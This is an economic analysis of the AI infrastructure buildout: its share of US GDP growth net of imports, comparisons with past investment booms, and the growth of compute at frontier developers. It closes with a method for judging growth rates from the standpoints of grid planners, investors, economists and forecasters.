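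In the best-known estimate of AI's contribution, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software supplied 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. These categories make up only about 4% of GDP, but they were growing fast while the rest of the economy hardly grew. Statistics at the time showed GDP shrinking at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter and growing at 3.8% in the second. The average is 1.6%, so these categories contributed about 1.5 percentage points.

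The Bureau of Economic Analysis has since revised those growth rates to 0.1% and 4%, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). If the investment figures had not changed, the same 1.5 points would now be a little over 70% of growth.

A more serious objection is that much of the equipment came from abroad. GDP measures what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

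Suppose an American company buys a $3 million server rack from a factory in Mexico. Investment and imports each rise by $3 million, and GDP does not change. Statisticians subtract imports because the investment total includes goods that Americans bought but did not make, so the subtraction does not mean that imports shrink the economy. Furman's 92% is therefore a share of the growth in spending, and it overstates how much of the growth in American production came from AI.

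In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) make the correction by subtracting the contribution of imported technology from that of information-processing equipment and software.

| Quarter of 2025 | Technology investment, net of imports | GDP growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | almost 0.3 points | −0.6% |
| Second | 0.6 points | 3.8% |
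| Third | 0.2 points | 4.3% |

In the first quarter, the correction cuts technology's contribution to growth from over 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. Over the half-year that Furman studied, it cuts technology's share of growth from 92% to about 28%. Carpinelli and colleagues put the average share for all nine months at around 20%, although their rounded quarterly figures give about 15%. Consumer spending contributed more than technology in every quarter, from 0.4 points in the first to 2.4 in the third.

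Higher estimates of AI's effect on growth probably do not subtract imports. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) cites estimates that AI investment added about one percentage point to American growth in 2025. TechForge (2026) reports that a White House paper put the boost to GDP at 1.3% in the first half of 2025.

### The contribution since late 2025

Soto and colleagues use a broader measure that includes data-centre construction and power facilities. They also reduce the import figure, because households buy some of the imported computers. Their results, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), vary widely from quarter to quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending added 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth and imports subtracted 0.61, for a net contribution of 0.14 points. In the first quarter of 2026, the net contribution was 0.73 points, about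 a third of the economy's 2.1% growth.

A contribution to growth is easier to compare over time in percentage points than as a share of growth, because the share can be large just because growth is weak. Brown's figures show the economy growing at only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, so a contribution of 0.14 points was about 70% of growth. In the third quarter, when the economy grew 4.3%, the same contribution would have been 3%.

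American GDP again grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first official estimate, investment in computers rose at a 37.4% rate and investment in software at 9.6%. But *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, leaving a net contribution close to zero.

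That quarter probably makes AI look less important than it was. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* links the surge in imports partly to companies stocking up before new American tariffs in December. Equipment that arrives early goes into inventories, which the national accounts record separately from investment in computers. Subtracting all of the quarter's imports therefore removes goods that the computer investment figure does not yet include.

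The correction may also subtract some income that Americans earned. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Asia, and about three-quarters of its revenue is gross margin. This happens if trade statistics record a chip's full price as an import with no matching export for the design work. Carpinelli and colleagues mention this possible error but do not estimate its size.

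AI also adds to the economy through the services that finished data centres sell. When Carpinelli and colleagues measured the output of technology industries instead of investment, they found that those industries contributed 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points to growth in the first two quarters of 2025, or about 40% of the total. This is a generous estimate of AI's contribution, because those industries do much besides AI. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the AI computing done in the United States in 2025 would have cost $219 billion to rent, more than twice as much as in 2024. That is about 0.7% of GDP, and unlike investment, it would continue if companies stopped buying chips, at least until the chips they own wore out.

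### Railways, telecoms and Apollo

AI investment is 1–2% of GDP, similar to the telecoms boom of the 1990s and well below the railway boom. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Advisor Perspectives (2025), compared AI spending of 1.2% of GDP with 1% for telecoms at their peak and 6% for American railways. On those figures, AI's share of GDP was 20% of the railways' peak share, which may be the origin of an online claim that railway spending reached 20% of GDP.

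A working paper from the College of William & Mary, quoted by the forum commenter tripletao, gives lower figures for railway investment: about 2.5% of GDP in the 1830s and 1840s and 2.9% in the 1850s, with 4.3% for 1848–1854. These may not conflict with Kedrosky's 6%, because they are averages for periods before the Civil War and his figure is a peak.

*The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) puts telecoms investment at 1.2% of GDP at its peak in 2000 and housing investment at 6.6% in 2005. Analysts expect hyperscalers' capex to average about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4% in 2025. This capex presumably includes spending on foreign data centres. If 72% of it is spent in the United States, the domestic figure is about 2.2% of GDP, nearly twice the telecoms peak.

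The Apollo programme cost about 0.7% of GDP in 1966. *Just how much are we spending on AI?* takes each project's most expensive year and divides the spending by that year's GDP. AI spending has passed Apollo's share of GDP on all the measures above, though only narrowly on Epoch AI's 0.8%. Apricitas says AI has also far exceeded the peak of electrification, but gives no figure for electrification and includes software in its AI total.

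| Boom | Share of US GDP | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 6% | peak | Kedrosky |
| Railways | 4.3% | 1848–1854 | William & Mary paper |
| Housing | 6.6% | peak, 2005 | Slok |
| Telecoms | 1.0–1.2% | peak, 2000 | Kedrosky, Slok |
| Apollo | 0.7% | peak, 1966 | *Just how much are we spending on AI?* |
| AI | 1–2% | within the US, 2026 | range derived above |
| Hyperscaler capex | about 3% | forecast, 2027–2029 | Slok |

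BIS publications seem to disagree about how the AI boom compares with earlier investment booms. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees wrote in January 2026 that it was "not particularly large by historical standards". They find that AI raised investment by about 1% of GDP, which matched the American shale boom and was half the size of the dot-com boom. Japan's property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom of the 2000s were each more than five times as large. Six months later another BIS paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), ranked AI "among the largest technology-driven investment booms in US history".

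Both statements can be true, because mining and property booms are not driven by technology, and AI spending rose quickly in the time between them. The comparison with the dot-com boom is also uneven, because the dot-com figure covers all IT equipment and software, while the AI figure covers only data centres and IT factories. By the broader dot-com measure, IT investment had reached 5% of GDP by mid-2025, above its peak in 2000.

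AI investment stands out more for how fast it has grown. A chart by the investment company Vanguard shows its share of GDP rising by about 1.1 percentage points in less than four years. Railways and post-war car manufacturing each gained about 1.3 points but took around five years, and telecoms took more than five years to gain 1.2. Only oil and gas rose about as fast. If Slok's forecast is right, hyperscalers' capex will rise by another 1.6 points of GDP between 2025 and 2027, faster than any boom on Vanguard's chart.

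Railway building went on for much longer than the AI buildout has so far. The William & Mary averages for railway investment from the 1830s to the 1850s add up to about 79% of one year's GDP. Hyperscalers' capex for 2025 and 2026 together comes to under 4% of a year's GDP, and Slok's forecast would bring the total to about 13% by 2029. If they spent 3% of GDP a year after that, they would match the railway total in about 2051.

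### Chips wear out faster than railways

All these comparisons use gross investment, which counts everything companies buy. Net investment subtracts depreciation, so it shows how much the stock of assets has grown. A server that lasts six years loses about a sixth of its value each year, far more than a railway that lasts 40.

The table shows net investment as a share of gross investment, assuming that each asset loses value evenly over its life, starting the year after purchase, and that spending has grown at a constant rate for at least that long.

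| Growth in spending | Assets last 3 years | Assets last 6 years | Assets last 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% a year | 62% | 77% | 96% |
| 10% a year | 17% | 27% | 76% |

While spending grows 70% a year, asset lifetimes have only a moderate effect on net investment, because most of the equipment is new. They matter far more once growth slows. If companies spent 3% of GDP on six-year servers and raised that spending by 10% a year, net investment would be 0.8% of GDP. With the same spending on railways, it would be 2.3%. AI investment combines short-lived and long-lived assets, and about a third goes on the long-lived ones, such as buildings.

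Apricitas reports that the physical assets on big technology companies' books grew by more than $215 billion in a year, after depreciation. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $370 billion on capital projects in 2025. The two figures may not cover exactly the same companies, but they suggest that net investment was roughly 60% of gross.

Gross investment is the better measure of how much labour, material and borrowing the buildout takes from the rest of the economy, while net investment is a better guide to what will be left afterwards. Neither measures computing power, which can keep growing even when net investment is zero.

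Carpinelli and colleagues argue that short chip lifetimes are less worrying than they seem, because a data centre can earn back its cost in about a year. In their example, a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs costs $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6–10.1 million a year. That income assumes quoted cloud prices and a rack that is always in use. A one-gigawatt site holds almost 7,000 such racks, which would bring in at least $44 billion a year at those prices. Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre brings in $10–12 billion a year. At that rate, a site that cost $38 billion would take three to four years to pay for itself, even before running costs. That is much closer to the life of the chips.

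### What happened when earlier booms ended

Overbuilding has sometimes left useful infrastructure. Investment in Britain rose from 5% to 13% of GDP between 1844 and 1847 as companies rushed to build railways, according to *Revolutionary road*. It then fell by half, and unemployment doubled, but the main lines of England's rail network were built during the boom. American telecoms companies were using less than 3% of their fibre-optic lines when the sector crashed in 2002, and much of the unused fibre could stay in the ground until internet traffic grew enough to need it.

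Surplus chips could not sit unused for nearly as long as the fibre did, because after five years newer chips would do several times as much work per watt. The buildings, substations and grid connections would keep more of their value. But AI chips were still scarce in late 2026, whereas the fibre was idle even before the crash.

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees looked at what followed six earlier investment booms in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. In the year after a boom ended, GDP growth was on average more than one percentage point lower than during the boom. The largest drop followed the dot-com boom, which was small relative to GDP. The researchers found little evidence that the booms raised growth over the next five years. Six cases are too few to predict what would follow an AI investment boom, and other events affected growth in each of them.

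*The AI investment race* gives a reason companies might build too much. If each expects only a few firms to dominate the market, each has reason to invest early and heavily, even when the industry would earn more by investing less. In the BIS model, companies invest about 50% more than would be best for society, and up to three times the best amount if demand responds weakly to price. These figures depend on the model's assumption that companies are racing for a few dominant positions, and they don't measure how much overbuilding has happened.

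If AI investment in the United States fell, imports would fall too, which would reduce the loss to American output. If that investment is 1–2% of GDP, halving it in a year would directly take 0.5–1 percentage points off growth in spending. Soto and colleagues estimate that imports offset roughly 80% of the contribution from AI-related spending in the last quarter of 2025 and 40% in the first quarter of 2026. If imports offset the same share of a fall, the direct loss to American output would be only 0.1–0.6 points, and foreign suppliers would bear the rest. Taiwan would be especially exposed, since its chip exports have helped its GDP grow 12.4% since late 2024.

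A fall in share prices could hurt American growth more than the lost construction and equipment orders. The BIS found that households' shareholdings have more than doubled relative to their income since 2010 (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*). A fall in AI companies' shares would therefore cut consumer spending, which has been the largest source of American growth throughout the boom, by more than a similar fall once would have.

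## Is the growth fast beside past computing growth and what frontier AI has used?

The AI buildout is growing fast compared with computing in the past. The compute sold in AI chips has multiplied by 2.5 each year since 2024, while Moore's law gives about 1.4 and the world's computing capacity grew about 1.6-fold a year in the decades around 2000. But this growth is slow compared with that of the companies that train the most capable AI models, which have roughly quadrupled their compute every year. They could grow faster than the world's supply of chips only by taking a rising share of it.

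### Moore's law and the world's computers

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 41% a year. The closest AI comparison is the performance of a single AI chip, which Epoch AI estimates is improving by 28–38% a year, depending on the number format. AI chips are therefore not improving unusually fast. AI compute grows faster mainly because companies buy many more chips each year.

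The computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Chips in these machines improved faster than AI chips in general because the owners of leading machines tend to buy the newest models. Computing power grew 2.7-fold a year in companies' machines and 1.9-fold in those of governments and universities.

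The world's total computing capacity is the better comparison for chip sales. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated in 2011 that the capacity of the world's general-purpose computers grew 58% a year between 1986 and 2007. At that rate, capacity increases tenfold in five years, compared with 98-fold for growth of 2.5 times a year.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates AI's relative growth. Hilbert and López counted every kind of general-purpose computer, including types that had stopped growing, while AI chips are a young part of the market. H100-equivalents also include low-precision arithmetic, which older computers rarely used. Neither point comes close to explaining a tenfold difference.

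### Training runs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For frontier language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range four- to sixfold), or by a factor of about 10,000 among the five largest models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI also finds that training compute for AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.

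Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth, and they cannot keep getting longer. A developer that wants a model by a certain date has to choose when to start training. An early start gives more time, but with older chips, weaker methods and a smaller budget. If these together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount of training proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

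This is largest when L = 1/g. If a month of training achieves four times as much each year as it did the year before, g is ln 4, or 1.39, and the best run lasts about 0.72 years, just under nine months. Epoch AI expects that growth in training compute could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster. If a third of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) disappeared, fivefold growth would fall to about 2.9-fold.

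Recent training runs are harder to measure because developers now disclose little about them. In mid-2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI released that model in 2025. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, could repeat the run in about six days if its chips ran at a third of their peak speed. Developers may have trained much larger models without saying so, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they also use a lot of compute for experiments to find better training methods. A developer's total compute is therefore a better guide to how much it needs than its largest training run.

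### What OpenAI and Anthropic use

OpenAI's total is the best documented. The company has disclosed that its data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The total therefore grew 17-fold in two years, or slightly more than fourfold a year. Power roughly tripled each year, and more efficient chips accounted for the rest of the growth.

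OpenAI's spending provides a check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides reported cloud spending by the price of renting chips and gets 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the estimate for that date. For the end of 2024 it gets 506,000, with a wide margin of error. These figures imply that OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025 rather than 4.5-fold, so "about four times a year" could be somewhat too high.

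Anthropic's compute seems to have grown even faster, about 5.7-fold, from 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later. But the first figure is derived from Anthropic's spending, and the second from an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Anthropic's cloud spending rose only 2.7-fold in 2025. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google and capacity that arrived late in the year may each explain part of the difference.

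| Compute spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | about $50 billion planned |
| Anthropic | $0.43 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | almost $19 billion in nine months |

The 2026 figure for Anthropic is the sum of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a trend of fourfold growth a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

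Some of the increase in Anthropic's compute spending reflects higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute commitments, which were priced significantly higher than its multi-year contracts. That was about half of its compute bill, so its computing power probably grew less than its spending.

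Both companies have planned to spend much more. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised its compute spending target from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July. Anthropic's commitments had reached $895 billion by the autumn, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Rijo describes them as stretching over two decades. The contracts probably call for more in some years than in others, but spread evenly they would come to about $45 billion a year, only slightly above the third-quarter rate. The total alone therefore does not show that Anthropic's spending will keep quadrupling.

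Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support this spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. It describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for the compute to make AI better still. The loop weakens if revenue growth slows. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

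### The largest single data centre

The record for compute at a single site has grown 3.3 times a year, which is also faster than chip sales. The record was about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, when xAI's first Colossus opened, and Colossus 2 now has about 1.5 million. The growth rate is estimated from only ten record-holding sites. When Epoch AI varied the sites' sizes and opening dates within their likely errors, most of the estimates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

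Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. QTS, a data-centre operator, is building a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that is due to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Hyperion would be about 30% below the 3.3-fold trend line, which is well within the trend's margin of error. Large sites open at irregular intervals, so a year without a new record would be weak evidence of a slowdown.

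| Quantity | Growth per year | Increase over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 1.4 times | 6-fold |
| World general-purpose computing, 1986–2007 | 1.6 times | 10-fold |
| AI chip sales since 2024 | 2.5 times | 98-fold |
| Largest AI data centre since 2024 | 3.3 times | about 390-fold |
| OpenAI's compute, 2023–2025 | about 4 times | about 1,000-fold |
| Training compute of frontier models since 2020 | about 5 times | about 3,000-fold |

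### How long can a share keep rising?

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 18% of the roughly 16 million then running, up from probably closer to 11% a year earlier. The five largest developers, which also include Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI, had about 6.1 million, or 38%. The other chips run services such as advertising and video recommendations, smaller developers' models, and AI for biology or robotics.

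If developers' compute multiplies by a each year and the world's by b, their share after t years is

share = starting share × (a ÷ b)^t

Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. It doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

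The time left depends heavily on both numbers. The world total tripled in 2025, but its growth should slow towards the 2.5-fold growth rate of chip sales.

| Starting share | Developers' growth | World growth | Share doubles in | Share reaches 100% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 20% | 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 40% | 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 years | 3.2 years |
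| 40% | 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |

The last two rows roughly show the position of all five developers together if each tries to quadruple. In practice, growth would slow well before 100%, because Google and Meta need chips for their main businesses and other customers hold long contracts. Taking over that capacity can be expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than twice what it spent on compute in 2025.

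OpenAI's plans imply slightly slower growth, as the company expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold. With chips that do 40% more work per watt each year, its compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year.

### What would fourfold growth cost without a rising share?

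Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they can quadruple their own only if the whole industry does. After allowing for better price-performance, spending must multiply each year by

4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7 or 4 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 3.1

The first figure assumes that compute per dollar grows 49% a year, as it has recently, and the second assumes an older average of about 30%. Hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing about 70% a year on trend. It doubled in the year to autumn 2026, but even that faster growth would fall short.

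| Year | Capex at 2.7 times a year | Capex at 3.1 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 2029 | $7 trillion | $9–10 trillion |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | $29 trillion |

The $1 trillion starting point comes from Epoch AI and now looks low compared with forecasts of $1.5 trillion for 2027. By 2030, spending would be about a sixth to a quarter of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI concludes that spending could grow this fast only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

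The first year would require faster growth than the table shows. With a stock of 100 and last year's sales of 60, as in the earlier example of flat sales, quadrupling the stock requires sales of 300, five times last year's. Spending would have to rise 3.4-fold to 3.8-fold that year, and then grow at the lower rates above.

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates how much of the world's output a planner should invest in AI. In the model, more compute and better algorithms let AI perform a larger share of the economy's tasks. With the model's standard settings, the best initial investment is roughly $25 trillion, about 25 times what companies now spend in a year. The figure is so high because full automation would multiply output many times over, which makes reaching it even slightly sooner worth trillions of dollars.

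That figure is a doubtful guide to real investment. The planner acts on an assumed relationship between compute and automation, but nobody knows how much compute full automation would take, or whether compute would be enough. The planner also counts benefits to everyone, while a company gets back only what its customers pay. An extra $24 trillion also could not buy proportionally more chips, because memory makers have already sold out. GATE makes a reasonable case that AI could justify investment of more than $1 trillion a year if it can automate most work, but gives little help in judging whether AI can do that.

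### Would slower compute growth slow AI progress?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that it would. It starts from data collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. From 2019 to 2025 this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially.

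In the paper's model, time horizons depend on compute and algorithms, and researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Slower compute growth therefore slows the growth of time horizons both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. Because compute and time horizons have both grown steadily, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizons.

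Suppose frontier developers' compute has been growing fourfold a year. If growth fell to 2.5-fold, the length of tasks AI agents can complete would double about every 10.6 months instead of every 7. If it fell to 1.8-fold, roughly the growth in total AI compute that power forecasts imply, the doubling time would be 16.5 months, and tasks would become about 4.5 times longer over three years instead of 35 times.

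Epoch AI expects frontier compute growth to slow if spending does not accelerate, but sees no reason for progress to hit a "wall". The installed stock would keep growing for years even with flat chip sales, and developers can train new models on the chips they have. This is a good argument against expecting progress to stop, and it is consistent with the paper, which predicts slower progress.

Better algorithms are a stronger reply, because they can raise performance without extra chips. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models arrived while growth in chip sales was slowing, but the leading developers' compute was still growing about fourfold a year, so the index does not show what happens when that growth slows. OpenAI used about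 half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and with less compute it would run fewer experiments.

AI could also do more of the research itself. The paper explicitly assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without needing more hardware. Anthropic warns investors in its amended listing documents that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

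These are signs that AI is changing how developers work, but heavy use of agents does not show how much faster research goes. That depends mainly on how well extra research effort can replace experiments. If agents can choose better experiments, or learn the same things from smaller ones, progress could speed up even while compute growth slows. If most important ideas need large tests, thousands of agents would spend much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments, and running the agents also takes chips.

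"AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relies heavily on AI speeding up research, but its compute forecast is less dramatic. Romeo Dean, who wrote the forecast, expected the world's AI compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. Chip sales have since grown faster than that.

The forecast has held up well so far. Its growth rate implies about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 41 million at the end of 2026. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which 12–16 million were running. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the total sold will reach about 53 million by the end of that year, of which about 42 million will be running, assuming a one-quarter lag between sale and use.

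Dean also expected the leading developer to have 15–20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, or 15–20 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 11% at the end of 2025. Its planned 12 GW of capacity would provide about 14 million H100-equivalents at the current 1.2 million per gigawatt, and more with newer chips. If OpenAI carries out those plans, it would have about as much compute as the scenario's leading developer, and the main doubt about the scenario's timetable would be how much AI can accelerate research.

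## How should a given growth rate be judged?

The same growth rate can be large for one decision and small for another. If spending on data-centre chips grew 30% a year, power grids would come under great pressure, but the largest technology companies could probably finance the growth, and AI forecasters would call it a slowdown.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Name the decision. A utility that is considering a new power line needs a different comparison from an investor who is considering a bond.
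2. State what is growing and in what unit. It could be dollars, H100-equivalents or gigawatts, annual sales or installed stock, in one country or worldwide.
3. Convert the claim to a yearly rate. If a quantity multiplies by F over n years, its yearly growth factor is F^(1/n).
4. Choose the benchmark that bears on the decision.
5. Compare like with like, by putting the claim and the benchmark in the same unit and matching their dates and places.
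6. Say what result would change the verdict.

The market research firm IDC, quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, expects yearly investment in AI infrastructure to rise from $318 billion in 2025 to more than $1 trillion by 2029. Investment would more than triple in four years, growing by at least 33% a year.

An average annual growth rate can hide large differences between years. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that on November 13, 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI accelerators. The firm now expects spending to rise from $392 billion in 2026 to $923 billion in 2030, an average of 24% a year. But it expects growth of 60% in 2027, 21% in 2028, 5% in 2029 and 16% in 2030. By this forecast, a lender who planned for a steady 24% would expect too little growth in 2027 and too much in each of the next three years.

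The choice of unit can matter even more. In the same forecast, the total area of silicon in accelerators grows 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029. SemiAnalysis expects prices to fall, so 2029 would look like a stall to an investor measuring growth in dollars, even though chip factories would be busier than ever.

| Who is judging | Typical decision | What to measure | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid planner | which lines and power plants to build | gigawatts added in the region | the region's peak demand and its past growth |
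| Chip supplier | how much equipment to order | wafers or memory needed each year | capacity that can open in time |
| Investor | whether to lend or buy shares | dollars spent | cash flow and AI revenue |
| Economist | how much the economy depends on the buildout | spending within the country | GDP and earlier investment booms |
| AI forecaster | when to expect new capabilities | compute | the growth AI developers have relied on |

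### Working through a claim of 30% a year

Suppose worldwide spending on data-centre AI chips grows 30% a year for four years. Several analysts expect growth close to this, including IDC (33%) and Futurum (34% in its base case). At 30%, spending would multiply by 2.9 (1.3⁴), from $392 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2030.

Most industries never grow this fast. Mature technology giants have recently grown 20–30% a year, according to You and Bye. World electricity demand grew about 3% in 2025.

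The amount of compute sold would grow faster than spending. With price-performance improving 49% a year, compute sold would multiply by about 1.9 each year (1.3 × 1.49) and by roughly 14 over the four years, or 13 if the 30% growth in spending includes inflation.

**The grid planner** needs to know how much power the chips will draw. If chips keep doing 40% more work per watt each year, the power needed for each year's new chips would grow by about 36% a year (1.9 ÷ 1.4). AI data centres added about 13 GW in 2025, and the recent trend in chip sales implies about 23 GW in 2026. At 36% growth, they would add 78 GW in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. The additions in 2030 alone would be more than two and a half times that capacity, and two and a half times what McKinsey forecasts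 for that year.

Whether the added load is large for a particular grid depends on the grid's share of the 78 GW and on its size. If a region received 1% of the total, the added load would be less than 1% of the record peak in Texas, but 16% of the peak on a grid that peaks at 5 GW.

**The chip supplier** can start with Bain's rule of thumb that a 20% rise in demand is likely to cause a shortage. Growth of 30% in accelerator spending exceeds that, but the rule applies to the whole semiconductor supply chain. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body, forecasts chip sales of $1.8 trillion in 2026, according to IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026). Accelerators make up about 22% of those sales, so 30% growth in accelerator spending adds only 6–7% to total demand. This figure is rough because the WSTS total may count the memory inside an accelerator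 twice.

Demand mainly strains the specialised stages, where AI takes most of the supply. If each packaging wafer carries 30% more compute every year, the number of wafers needed grows about 46% a year, or 2.1-fold over the two years to 2028. TSMC's average packaging capacity should grow 2.3-fold to 2.6-fold over the same period. So the growth is large by Bain's rule, but TSMC already plans to build enough packaging capacity for it. It is less certain that memory makers plan to build enough capacity.

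An investor can compare a given growth rate with the growth of operating cash flow at the five largest American spenders, which was about 29% over the past year and 23% a year on Epoch AI's longer trend. If their capital spending and cash flow are both $750 billion in 2026 and capital spending then grows 30% a year, they would be about $65 billion short in 2030 with cash flow growing 29% a year, or $425 billion short with it growing 23%. They could probably borrow either amount.

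Companies that can raise the money may still not earn it back. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year in revenue. Revenue would have to roughly double each year until 2028 to recover the spending planned through 2027. You and Bye call growth above 100% extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both achieved it.

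**The economist** should count only AI investment within the country, which is 1–2% of GDP in the United States. If that investment grows 30% a year while GDP grows 5% in current dollars, it would reach 2.3–4.7% of GDP in 2030. The low end is about twice the telecoms peak, and the high end is above the lower estimate for railways. At stable prices, a 30% rise would directly add only 0.3–0.6 percentage points to GDP growth in the first year, and imports would probably cancel 40–80% of that.

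**The AI forecaster** would see a slowdown. Compute sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year and the leading developers' own compute about fourfold, so 1.9-fold growth is low by either standard. Once the developers could no longer take a larger share of the chips, their compute would also grow 1.9-fold a year. The reasoning in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* implies that the length of tasks AI agents can complete would then double about every 15 months instead of every 7. Such delays accumulate, and under OpenAI's own compute projection, the paper's model predicts that agents able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability will arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

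### The same tests for compute that grows 2.5 times a year

If compute sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 45% more compute each year, spending has to grow about 72% a year. At that rate, it would reach about $3.5 trillion in 2030, 8.8 times its level four years earlier.

| Who is judging | Benchmark | Spending grows 30% a year | Compute grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
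| Grid planner | 30 GW of AI capacity in 2025 | adds 78 GW in 2030: very large | adds about 236 GW in 2030: more than McKinsey expects all data centres to have |
| Chip supplier | packaging capacity grows 2.3–2.6-fold by 2028 | needs 2.1-fold: large but planned for | needs 3.7-fold: shortage |
| Investor | cash flow grows 2.3–2.8-fold by 2030 | spending grows 2.9-fold: manageable | spending grows 8.8-fold: needs trillions of outside money |
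| Economist | peaks of 1.0–1.2% of GDP for telecoms and 4–6% for railways | 2.3–4.7% of GDP: large | 7–15% of GDP: larger than either |
| AI forecaster | sales have grown 2.5-fold a year, leading developers' compute about fourfold | 1.9-fold: slowdown | 2.5-fold: no change in sales growth |

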